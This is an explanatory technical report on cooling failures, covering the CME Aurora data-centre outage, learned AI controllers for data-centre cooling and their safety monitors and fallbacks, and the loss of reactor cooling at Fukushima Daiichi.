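Spare chillers are the first protection, and they work without interrupting the computers. They help most if they have their own towers, pipes and controls. Automatic controls could also block a change of mode that would leave too little cooling capacity. Industry executives told Bloomberg that Aurora lacked basic controls of this kind. Such controls would need only a few measurements and fixed limits, not AI control of the cooling plant.

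**Stored cold water** provides cooling while chillers restart or staff make repairs. One cubic metre of water absorbs more heat per degree of warming than all the air in the example hall. At full load, even the 100-cubic-metre tank would have lasted only a little over an hour, far less than the Aurora outage. A tank suits brief interruptions such as a power cut, after which the chillers may need several minutes to restart.

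**Pumps and fans on backup power** carry the stored cold to the servers. Without them, a full tank is useless during a power cut. Liquid-cooled racks need this protection most. Their pumps must run without interruption, so batteries must power them until a generator starts.

**Slowing the processors** reduces the heat they produce. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, so lowering both by 20% cuts that power to about half (0.8³). The server as a whole saves a smaller share, because memory and other parts keep drawing power and the fans speed up in warm air. In the example with five working chillers, reducing the heat by a sixth would be enough to stop the temperature rising. Slowing the processors is more suitable for AI training, which can take longer, than for an exchange, where uneven delays could favour some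 traders over others.

**An orderly shutdown** ends the service while the computers still work, so that staff can save data and tell users what is happening. In its 2025 annual report, CME Group described the halt as its own decision in response to the cooling failure. An oil trader in Singapore told Bloomberg that prices were still arriving when the alert came, and that his screen froze a few minutes later. This supports CME's account, but Carrier Management reported that the heat left the computers unable to operate. Both accounts could be true of different machines or different times.

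**An automatic cut-off** is the last resort. Processors commonly slow down near their temperature limit and switch off if they exceed it. This protects the hardware even if no one is watching, but it can interrupt unsaved work. Servers also reach their limits at different times, so a service that runs on many servers loses them in an unplanned order. An exchange must know exactly which trades it has completed, so it is much safer to stop trading before servers start switching themselves off.

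### The backup site that CME did not use

CME had a second site in the New York area. According to CME Group's *Disaster Recovery Scenarios*, an undated customer guide, the site holds backup systems for all of the exchange's applications. The company carries out the switch from Aurora to New York itself, according to its *CME Globex Disaster Recovery Process*; the backup systems do not take over automatically.

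A person with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that CME chose to stay in Aurora because its information suggested the outage would be brief. The exchange kept assuring clients by email that it would have a solution in the "near term". The estimate was wrong, but waiting was reasonable if CME believed it. CME Group's undated *CME Globex Disaster Recovery* sets a target of resolving such an event within four hours, after which customers get 45 minutes to enter orders before trading opens. On that timetable, moving would make sense only if the repair were likely to take longer than 4 hours and 45 minutes.

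Moving to the backup also required work from customers. CME Group's *Disaster Recovery Guidelines for Co-Location Customers* tells firms with servers in Aurora to start their own recovery plans and connect to the backup if the whole site fails. Many would have had to do this on a holiday night. If some had failed, the market would have reopened with fewer buyers and sellers, and those firms could not have adjusted their positions.

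Comparing repair time with switching time can favor waiting all night, because waiting looks better than switching whenever the latest estimate puts the repair within the next few hours, however long the markets have already been closed. A deadline set in advance prevents this. The table shows when trading could have resumed, assuming CME met its target for the switch.

| Start of the switch | Markets open, Chicago time | Length of the halt |
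|---|---|---|
| Immediately, at 8:41 pm | 1:26 am | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| After one hour | 2:26 am | 5 hours 45 minutes |
| After 4 hours 45 minutes | 6:11 am | 9 hours 30 minutes |
| No switch, as happened | By 7:35 am | Almost 11 hours |

The third row follows the standard rule of waiting for as long as switching would take, then switching. Waiting is the right choice if the repair comes before then; otherwise, the halt lasts twice as long as it would have with an immediate switch. In November, this rule would have shortened the halt by less than an hour and a half. A one-hour deadline would have shortened it by about five hours, but would have caused some unnecessary switches in other outages.

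CyrusOne's early warning could have made a short deadline more practical. An exchange with 16 hours' notice can call in staff and ask customers to test their connections to the backup before deciding whether to move.

An exchange may also have an incentive to wait, because it decides whether to move but bears only part of the harm from a long halt. CME told investors that the impact on its business was "limited and not material", while Bursa Malaysia lost a day of derivatives trading and banks turned clients away.

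An automatic switch would remove the delay but create other risks. If a broken connection made the New York site take over while Aurora was still running, both could match the same orders, and CME would have to work out which trades were valid. A false alarm would also force every customer to reconnect. Leaving the final decision to a person is sensible if they have a time limit and do not need to trust a single forecast.

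CME's backup site in New York had its own building and cooling, but the decision to use it depended on information about repairs at the failed site in Aurora.

CME scheduled a test of the New York site for 24 October 2026, as part of an annual industry exercise. CME Group's *CME Globex Disaster Recovery Testing for the FIA Industry Exercise* invited all trading firms to take part and required them to connect from outside Aurora. The test can show whether the firms' connections work, but it cannot show how quickly CME would decide to move there during a real failure, because it was planned for three hours on a Saturday, with live markets closed.

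### Overheating at cloud providers in 2026

Cooling problems were among the main causes of the year's largest cloud outages, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). On 7 May, high temperatures in a single data centre in northern Virginia disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS moved traffic for most services away from the affected availability zone, a group of one or more data centres designed to work independently of the region's other zones. Bringing extra cooling online took longer than AWS had expected, according to CNA's *Amazon reports cloud outage at North Virginia data center*.

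AWS had other zones already running, so it could move much of the work without first starting a standby site, but the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still had an extended outage of its main trading services. AWS reportedly resolved the problem by 11:30 am on Friday, but some services in the region were still timing out more than an hour later, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*. CME Direct also had technical trouble that night, but CME did not identify the cause.

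CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, responded more selectively when cooling faltered in one of its zones on 20 November 2026. It powered down some of its computers to reduce the heat, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site. This form of load shedding sacrifices some customers' work to give the remaining machines a better chance of staying within their temperature limits.

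## A learned controller for data-centre cooling and its safeguards

Staff at the Aurora data centre ran its cooling plant with little automation. Google, by contrast, announced in August 2018 that a machine-learning system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported a claim by DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, that nobody had deployed an autonomous industrial control system at this scale before.

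A learned controller can save a lot of energy, but a bad decision can overheat a hall, so Google kept its conventional controls as a backup. Whether a backup like this works depends on when it takes over and whether it relies on the same sensors, power and staff as the AI.

### Google's five-minute loop

In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who decided whether to apply them. Staff learned practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that applied the settings itself.

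Every five minutes, this system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety limits, and sent it to the data centre. The local control system checked the settings again before applying them.

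Google measured that the plant at first used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control, and about 30% less after nine months. MIT Technology Review reported savings of around 40% for the earlier system, which only made recommendations. Google restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings, which may explain its lower savings, but the 30% and 40% figures may also have different baselines.

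*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's controller as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, although it is often cited as one. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions how to get the most reward over time. The survey would require a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control. The distinction matters little for safety, because in both cases a neural network's predictions determine how the plant runs.

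### Eight safeguards and what they withstand

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. One of them estimates how reliable the prediction for each possible action is, and discards actions with low confidence. They give no formula, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe one for a similar controller. They train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points, and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. The controller keeps an action only if

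μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction for a quantity such as water temperature, σ is the spread of the predictions, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the limit is 8.5°C, the average prediction is 8.0°C, the spread is 0.3°C and α is 2. The cautious estimate is then 8.6°C, so the controller rejects the action even though the average prediction is within the limit.

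The chosen settings must pass two checks, one in the cloud against limits set by the operators and one on site against the local system's own limits. The safeguards also include continuous monitoring of the plant and constant communication between the plant and the cloud. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao do not define. The transfer is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the plant. Conventional rules on site are the backup, and staff can override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

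Gamble and Gao do not describe how the system responds to a lost connection or a faulty sensor, so the table shows what each mechanism could do, based on its design.

| Safeguard | The cloud connection fails | A sensor gives wrong readings | The AI stops or sends bad settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | No effect, because no new settings arrive | May reject actions if the readings look unusual | May miss the AI's own errors |
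| Checks in the cloud and on site | The on-site check still works but has nothing new to check | Can approve settings that do not suit the real temperature | The on-site check blocks settings outside its limits |
| Operator-set limits | Keep the last settings within a known range | Restrict how far wrong the settings can be | Restrict how far wrong the settings can be |
| Constant communication | Silence can trigger a handover | No effect | Silence can reveal a stopped AI but not a bad setting |
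| Monitoring and automatic failover | Still work if they run on site | Can miss the problem if they use the same sensor | Hand over once the AI breaks a limit |
| Gradual transfer to ordinary rules | The rules can run the plant without the cloud | The rules may also misjudge how much cooling the hall needs | The rules replace the AI |
| Human override | Works on site | Works if staff notice the error by other means | Works if staff act in time |

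A lost connection is the easiest failure to handle, provided the on-site equipment detects it. Otherwise, the cooling plant might keep using the last settings it received while the computers start producing more heat. A watchdog timer could prevent this by handing control to the ordinary rules if, for example, no valid settings arrive for two cycles, or ten minutes.

Cooling equipment takes time to respond, so if the failover waits until the AI has broken a limit, it may act too late unless the limits are strict enough to allow for the delay.

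### Field trials since 2018

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, tested their controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the controller and Trane's ordinary rules ran the plant on alternate days. Every five minutes, the controller evaluated about 100,000 combinations of settings, subject to 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

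Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to specify every limit in advance. The limits sometimes conflicted, leaving no allowed action. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the controller returns control to the ordinary rules when it has no safe action. This is a sensible trigger for a handover because it works before anything has overheated.

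In the historical data, the ordinary rules had often used the same settings, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use well while ignoring the settings. Such a network scores well on accuracy but cannot be used to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Luo and colleagues therefore tested whether the predictions changed as engineers would expect when a setting changed.

Meta has used a learned controller to set the airflow in one of its data-centre regions since 2021. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the company trained the controller in a physics-based simulation to avoid experimenting on live servers, and the simulation could include conditions that had never occurred at the real site. Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

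*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that sets the fan speeds and water valves of air-cooling units. A group led by researchers at Tsinghua University trained the controller only on past operating data and tested it in 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. The controller runs on a server inside the building, so it does not depend on a cloud connection. The operator first let it control 4 units per room, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. During the first two stages, the other units stayed under conventional control and could have compensated for some mistakes.

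| Trial | Reported saving | Breaches of limits | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, two sites | 9% and 13% of the cooling plant's energy | About as frequent as under the ordinary rules | Return to the ordinary rules |
| Meta, one region | 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water | No temperatures outside the specification | None described |
| Zhan and colleagues, two rooms | 14% to 21% of the air-cooling units' energy, relative to server load | None in over 2,000 hours, with a limit of 25°C | No automatic fallback described |

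The percentages are not comparable, because each refers to a different part of the cooling system. In the Chinese trial, the air-cooling units used only about 4% to 6% as much electricity as the servers. The largest savings there were about 1% of the servers' consumption, and the figures exclude the chillers that supplied the cold water.

The absence of temperature breaches over 2,000 hours in China is encouraging, but the period is short. If breaches occur at a constant rate, this record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one about every four weeks. Zhan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method only penalises high temperatures during training, which may not ensure safety in unusual conditions.

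The controller averages its latest decision with the previous four to avoid abrupt changes. With decisions five minutes apart, a new one takes 20 minutes to have its full effect. This works for gradual changes in load but could be too slow in an emergency, since a hall can overheat within minutes.

Evidence from 2026 comes mostly from companies and simulations. In a press release, FLUIX AI (2026) reported that its software had controlled the cooling of a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months within limits set by the operators, without breaching the site's service agreements. The company used a model to estimate the savings at 0.4 MWh a day, or about 17 kW on average. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) tested its controller on a digital copy of a real data centre.

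The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms. Another review, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), found few full-scale deployments in real buildings. In one configuration tested in *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, learned control without access to individual valves was worse than the rule-based baseline at keeping temperatures in the desired range.

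### The Simplex architecture

Google's arrangement resembles a design called the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s for control software they could not fully verify. It is a form of runtime assurance, which checks a system's safety during operation instead of relying only on tests beforehand. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor, or decision module, checks whether its actions are safe. If they are not, a simpler fallback controller takes over. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the monitor and the fallback in advance, but not the advanced controller.

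The fallback does not need to perform as well as the advanced controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, whose backup controller only rolls the aircraft and pulls up. A fallback for cooling could similarly run the fans faster than necessary and waste energy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can affect the physical system only while the safety mechanism allows it.

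The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A hall at 31.9°C is still within a limit of 32°C, but if it is warming quickly, it may be too late for any controller to keep it there. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it is within the limits, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within them from that state. The monitor must hand over to the fallback while the state is still recoverable. A common method is to subtract a safety margin from the limit, based on how fast the system can change and how often the monitor checks it.

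Calculating the recoverable states in advance makes the check fast, but the result may be too cautious, which would reduce the benefit of the learned controller. If the controller saves 15% while in control but the fallback runs the plant a fifth of the time, the overall saving falls to 12%. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), other designs calculate safety during operation, and some use a stored safe plan if the calculation does not finish in time.

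The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it switches back as soon as the temperature drops slightly, repeated switching between the two controllers may make the plant unstable, even if each is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends keeping the fallback in control for a minimum period, called a dwell time, so that the system can settle.

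### When to hand over

Suppose air enters the servers in a hall at 27°C, which *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives as the recommended upper limit. The operator's absolute limit is 32°C. A fault in the learned controller makes the temperature rise by 0.5°C a minute, and the fallback needs 6 minutes to take effect.

During those 6 minutes, the hall warms by another 3°C. The monitor must therefore hand over to the fallback by the time the hall reaches 29°C, which takes 4 minutes. If it waited until 31°C, the hall would reach 34°C before the fallback stopped the rise.

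More generally, the latest safe handover temperature is

T = L − r(d + c) − e,

where L is the limit, r is the rate of warming, d is the time the fallback needs, c is the time between checks, and e is the most by which the sensor may read too low. The basic example assumes continuous checks and a perfect sensor. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | Latest handover |
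|---|---|
| Basic example | 29°C |
| The monitor checks once a minute | 28.5°C |
| The monitor checks once a minute and the sensor may read 0.5°C too low | 28°C |
| The monitor checks every five minutes | 26.5°C |
| The hall warms by 1°C a minute | 26°C |
| The fallback needs only 2 minutes | 31°C |

If the monitor checks every five minutes, the hall at 27°C is already too warm for a safe handover, so the monitor has to check more often than a controller like Google's chooses new settings. A hall at 27°C is also too warm if it is warming by 1°C a minute, because even with continuous checks and a perfect sensor, it can warm by at most 0.83°C a minute and still be handed over safely.

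A monitor could use the measured rate of warming instead of assuming the worst case. If the hall is warming by only 0.1°C a minute, the handover can wait until 31.4°C, which avoids many unnecessary switches. But if two readings taken a minute apart may each be wrong by 0.1°C, the calculated rate may be wrong by 0.2°C a minute, and the temperature predicted for six minutes later by 1.2°C. Averaging over a longer period reduces the error but delays the response.

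In liquid-cooled AI racks, the safety margin can disappear before the cooling responds. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the response time of real cooling loops at 30 to 50 seconds, while an AI workload can reach full power in 2 seconds. A rack warming by 0.5°C a second would heat up by 20°C if the cooling took 40 seconds to respond. To stay within the study's limit of 78°C, the handover would have to happen by 58°C.

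In the study's simulation, the conventional controller often let the temperature exceed 78°C because it reacted only after the rack had warmed. A controller that received advance notice of each job kept the rack below the temperature at which the chips slow down. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management* describes a commercial product that responds to the racks' power use before their temperature rises, and claims that this cuts the response delay from minutes to under 10 seconds.

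These results suggest that an older controller may not be a safe fallback. If it cannot keep the racks cool under their normal workload, there may be no safe time to switch to it. The fallback would also have to reduce the workload or slow the chips, so it would need some control over the computers as well as the cooling.

### When the reserve shares a weakness

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. The monitor and the fallback must work correctly. A fault in a shared sensor, computer or power supply can therefore make the whole system fail, which is known as a common-cause failure.

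As with the standby generators, shared failures soon account for most of the cases in which both controllers are lost. If the fallback alone would fail to take over in 1 of 100 failures of the learned controller, but 10% of those failures also disable the fallback or the monitor, the hall loses both controllers in about 11 of 100.

**A shared sensor** is especially dangerous if its wrong readings look plausible. If the sensor reads 1°C too low in the basic example, the monitor hands over at a real temperature of 30°C, and the hall reaches 33°C. If the reading is stuck at 27°C, the monitor never hands over, and the hall passes its limit after 10 minutes. Comparing the outputs of several neural networks does not help, because they all receive the same wrong reading.

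Luo and colleagues found such errors in their own plants, where temperature sensors drifted over time and their readings jumped when staff recalibrated them. Their controller learned to compensate for some of these errors, but a simple monitor with a fixed limit would not. The researchers could detect drift by comparing a chiller's sensor with one in the common pipe when only that chiller was running, since the two should then show nearly the same temperature.

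A missing or impossible sensor reading is easier to handle than one that is wrong but plausible. *Machine-Learning-Assisted Hybrid Cooling of a Raspberry Pi 5* (2026) describes an experiment with a single small computer in which an invalid reading or a critical temperature overrides the learned controller and sets the fan to maximum. The same principle suits a data centre, but the monitor also needs a second sensor to detect plausible errors.

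If the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback share a power supply, one power failure can stop all three. The monitor and the fallback therefore need backup power, as do the pumps and fans.

The learned controller's own settings may also leave the fallback less time to act. If the controller saves energy by letting the hall run at 27°C instead of 24°C, a hall warming by 0.5°C a minute reaches 32°C in 10 minutes instead of 16. Saving energy does not always require a warmer hall. In the Chinese trial, the air supplied to the servers was slightly cooler under the learned controller than under the conventional one.

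### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives advice on using AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment, such as those in power plants, waterworks and buildings. The advice is voluntary, unlike the stop functions that European law requires.

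Much of the advice follows the logic of the Simplex architecture. Operators should be able to return any AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for when to do so. They should also plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system and cover its possible failures in their existing safety procedures. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

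The guidance does not explain how to calculate the thresholds. It suggests returning to conventional systems if the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety requirements, but an output can look acceptable while the plant is running out of time to recover. The switching condition in the Simplex architecture provides a way to calculate thresholds that account for recovery time, at least for processes that engineers can model as accurately as the temperature of a data hall.

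CISA also recommends limiting what AI controls without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. But Google automated its cooling because staff found it too laborious to apply the AI's recommendations. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and someone who had to approve each one would probably stop examining them closely. It is more realistic for people to set the limits and approve any change to them, while an automatic monitor handles emergencies, since staff in the basic example would have only four minutes to notice the fault and act.

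A cloud-based controller is also hard to reconcile with CISA's advice on network connections, which favours designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems permanent access to it. Google's AI had to send settings back into the data centre every five minutes. Running the controller on site, as in the Chinese trial, avoids this connection and the risk of losing it, but the operator then has to maintain the server.

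CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, which would make human override less useful. Training and regular operation without the AI both help. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the plant ran on its ordinary rules every other day, which also showed that the fallback still worked. A site that ran without the AI one day a week would lose a seventh of its savings, reducing a 15% saving to about 13%.

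## Fukushima Daiichi: a shutdown that still needed power

Unlike a server, a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat in its fuel after it shuts down. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast, and the three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi power station shut down automatically, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the equipment that powered their cooling. The fuel in all three overheated and melted, and more than 164,000 people had to leave their homes.

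AI played no part in the accident. Sensors, relays and valves carried out the automatic steps according to fixed rules, and human operators did the rest.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the main international account, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, in 2015. It draws heavily on inquiries by Japan's government, its parliament and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), so it does not independently confirm their findings.

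### Heat after shutdown

A running reactor gets its heat from splitting uranium nuclei. Control rods stop this within seconds, but many of the fragments are radioactive and give off more heat as they decay. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a simple approximation for this decay heat in 1948:

P = 0.066 P₀ [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)].

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown in seconds, and T is how long the reactor had been running, also in seconds. The formula applies from about 10 seconds to 100 days after shutdown.

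Unit 1, the oldest reactor at the site, produced about 1,380 MW of heat at full power. If it had run at that level for a year, T would be about 31.5 million seconds. An hour after shutdown, the term in brackets would be 0.1944 − 0.0316 = 0.1628, so the reactor would still be producing 1.1% of its full-power heat, or 15 MW.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat in Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
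| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 55 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 15 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 6.5 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 3.5 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 1.9 MW |

These figures are rough, and other estimates put the one-hour value nearer 1.5%. The slow decline matters more than the exact numbers. The heat falls by only a little more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day, so when a backup runs out after a few hours, most of the heat still has to be removed.

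A kilogram of cold water absorbs about 2.6 megajoules as it warms up and boils away, so about 6 litres a second would have removed 15 MW of heat. A fire engine can pump that much, but not into a reactor at 70 times atmospheric pressure.

### Grid, generators, batteries, instruments

The earthquake damaged the plant's switchyard, a substation and the lines from the grid. The designers had planned for a loss of grid power, and emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. They restored power to all six units, three of which were already shut down for refuelling and inspection.

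The sea walls could hold back a tsunami of 5.5 metres, and they stopped the first wave at 15:27. About ten minutes later, a second wave ran up to a height of 14 to 15 metres and flooded the site. Unit 1 lost its electrical supplies in this order:

| Layer | Time of loss | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | About 14:47 | Earthquake damage to lines and switching equipment |
| Diesel generators | 15:37 | Flooding of the turbine building's basement |
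| Battery supply | Between 15:37 and 15:50 | Flooding of the power panel in the same basement |
| Control-room instruments | Between 15:37 and 15:50 | Loss of battery power |

The generators and the battery supply were meant to back each other up, but water in one basement disabled both. This was a common-cause failure, and the coupling factor was that both were installed low in the building. The wave also wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore that cooled most of the generators, so many of the generators could not have kept running even if their rooms had stayed dry.

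The plant's backup power had some diversity, since three of its 13 generators were air-cooled and did not need the seawater pumps. The air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 were on a ground floor and apparently escaped flood damage, but their switchgear in the basement below flooded, so their power could not reach the reactors. Only Unit 6's air-cooled generator, in a separate building on higher ground, kept supplying electricity. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* lists both the loss of the generators and the flooding of many power panels as causes of the blackout.

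One of the 13 generators was out of service for maintenance, and the flood cut off the power from 11 of the other 12. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, 11 of the 12 would fail together less than once in every 10²⁰ times they were needed.

The units had equipment and procedures to survive eight hours without AC power, assuming their batteries worked. The operators had no instructions for losing both AC power and the batteries. Unit 3's batteries stayed dry, so its staff could still read their instruments and control a steam-driven cooling pump. That pump ran until 11:36 the next morning, but the fuel in Unit 3 eventually melted too. The blackout lasted more than nine days in Units 1 and 2 and 14 days in Units 3 and 4, far longer than any of the reserves could last.

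### The isolation condenser

Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. In an isolation condenser, steam from the reactor rises into tubes submerged in a tank of cooler water. It condenses there and flows back to the reactor by gravity, while the water in the tank slowly boils off into the open air. Unit 1 had two of these loops, which together had enough water for eight hours of cooling.

However, the system has to start and stop. According to the American Nuclear Society, the design normally keeps the steam pipe open and the return pipe closed. When reactor pressure rises, a valve on the return pipe opens and circulation begins.

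Both loops started automatically after the earthquake. They cooled the reactor so quickly that operators stopped them at 15:03 to keep the cooling rate below 55°C an hour, a limit that protects the steel vessel from thermal stress. The operators then ran one loop in short bursts by opening and closing a battery-powered valve on its return pipe. They had closed the valve by about 15:34, three minutes before the blackout, so the condenser was off when the tsunami hit.

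Each pipe also had isolation valves inside and outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. If a pipe broke outside the containment, radioactive steam would escape and the reactor would lose water, so a control circuit signaled the valves to close when it detected a break. The designers made the circuit fail-safe, so it sent the same signal if it lost its own battery power.

The same principle had worked an hour earlier, when the grid failed. A protection system lost power and the main steam valves closed, which separated the reactor from its turbine and its normal cooling. This did no harm because the isolation condenser took over. When the condenser's valves later received a signal to close, Unit 1 had no other working system to cool the core.

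A valve that receives the order stays where it is unless its motor has electricity. The motors of the inner valves ran on AC power. If AC power failed before the control circuit lost its batteries, the inner valves stayed open. If the circuit failed first, they closed. If AC power failed while they were moving, they stopped partway. The outcome depended on the sequence in which water reached different pieces of equipment over about 13 minutes.

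### What the investigations disagree about

The IAEA's summary attributes the loss of cooling to the operators, who had stopped the condenser just before the tsunami, but its detailed chronology of Unit 1 attributes it to isolation valves that closed when the battery supply failed.

The Science Council of Japan (2017) supports the valve explanation. It estimates that the loss of AC and DC power left the isolation valves almost completely closed, and that the condenser did not work from then on. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* also blames the valves, and calls the design "fail-dangerous" in this situation. TEPCO's analysis claims more broadly that the loss of DC power shut down the core cooling of Units 1 to 3 one after another.

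The two explanations are compatible because they concern different valves. The condenser was off at 15:37 because of the operators' action. The steam supply valve had been open before the tsunami, but it showed as closed when some indicator lamps came back on that evening. Nobody had closed it, so the automatic order probably did.

The positions of the inner valves are less certain, and no investigation had confirmed them by the time of the IAEA's report. At 18:18, the operators opened the outer valves from the control room and saw a little steam above the building, but it soon stopped. They doubted that the system was sound and closed the return valve again at 18:25. A second attempt at 21:30 also produced steam only briefly. Instruments later showed water levels of 63% and 83% in the two tanks, compared with about 80% before the accident. Unless someone had refilled the tanks, the condenser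 had boiled off little water, as one would expect if the inner valves were nearly shut.

The operators' last stop was probably not the whole cause of the loss. Even if the procedure had been to leave one loop running during a tsunami warning, the closing order would probably have shut that loop too, so the valve logic also had to change.

Changing it involves a trade-off:

| When control power fails, the valve | If the reactor needs cooling | If the pipe has broken |
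|---|---|---|
| Closes | Cooling stops | The leak stops |
| Stays where it is | Cooling continues if it was already on | The leak continues if the valve was open |
| Opens | Cooling starts | Steam escapes outside the containment |

If the valves had stayed in place, Unit 1's condenser would still have been off, but staff would have had to reopen only one valve, outside the containment. They would still have had little time, because engineers estimated at 17:15 that the water would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. The operators first tried to restart the condenser at 18:18.

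An earthquake can cause both a blackout and a pipe break, so the combination is likely enough to design for. About a minute after the first shock, two workers saw water coming into the fourth floor of Unit 1's reactor building. The IAEA concluded that the shaking had spilled it from the fuel storage pool on the floor above, and found no data showing a leak from the reactor's pipes. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority re-examined the incident in 2014, along with the possibility of small coolant leaks and the status of the condenser. If the pipes had been leaking, closing the valves would have been at least partly right.

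The IAEA lists three fundamental safety functions for a nuclear plant: controlling the reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. The condenser's valves needed to be closed for confinement but open for removing heat, so a designer who calls such a valve fail-safe also has to state which function it protects.

### Cooling that needs no power

Newer designs rely more on passive cooling, which uses gravity, natural circulation or evaporation instead of pumps. The ESBWR, a successor to Unit 1's type of reactor, has isolation condensers with enough water for three days instead of eight hours.

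This gives staff more time, but they still have to refill the tank. A reactor the size of Unit 1 would still produce about 4.7 MW of heat after three days, enough to boil off more than 6 tonnes of water an hour. Passive systems also often depend on a valve being in the right position. Unit 1's condenser was passive in that it needed no pump, but it failed because of its valves and their electrical controls.

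Unit 2 shows how much the response to lost power matters. It lost its AC and battery power in the same flood, but before the blackout the operators had started a pump driven by steam from the reactor. They could no longer see whether it was working and assumed it had stopped. At 02:55 the next morning, more than 11 hours after the flood, a team reached the pump room and found it still running. Its designers had counted on at least four hours. The pump only delayed the damage, and Unit 2's fuel later melted.

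A passive system also needs instruments that still work when the main power supply fails, so that staff can tell whether the system is running and when to refill it. At a press conference at 03:06 on 12 March, a TEPCO managing director still believed that Unit 1's condenser was running, partly because the operators had not told the emergency centre that they had shut it off again.

### Portable equipment and separate supplies

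Portable pumps, generators and batteries can replace fixed equipment destroyed by a flood if they are stored where the water can't reach them. Staff at Fukushima had to improvise much of this replacement and ran into several problems.

High pressure in the reactor was the main obstacle to pumping in water. By 20:50, staff had opened valves by hand to connect a diesel-driven fire pump to the reactor, but the pump could inject water at no more than 0.79 megapascals, and the reactor was at 7.0. Staff had no working system to release the pressure. It eventually fell by a route that the operators did not control and could not identify, but by 01:48 the pump had stopped and staff could not restart it.

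They then turned to a fire engine. They took four hours to find the injection port among the debris and connect the engine, which began pumping at about 04:00, some 12.5 hours after the blackout began. The engine carried one tonne of water and had to drive back to a tank for more. By the Way-Wigner formula, Unit 1 was still producing about 7.7 MW of heat, so each load could absorb less than six minutes of that output, even if all the water reached the fuel. Continuous pumping did not begin until about 09:15.

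At 21:19, temporary batteries restored a water-level reading, which showed the water 20 centimetres above the fuel. The reading was probably false because water had evaporated from the part of the gauge used as a reference, a problem that battery power could not fix.

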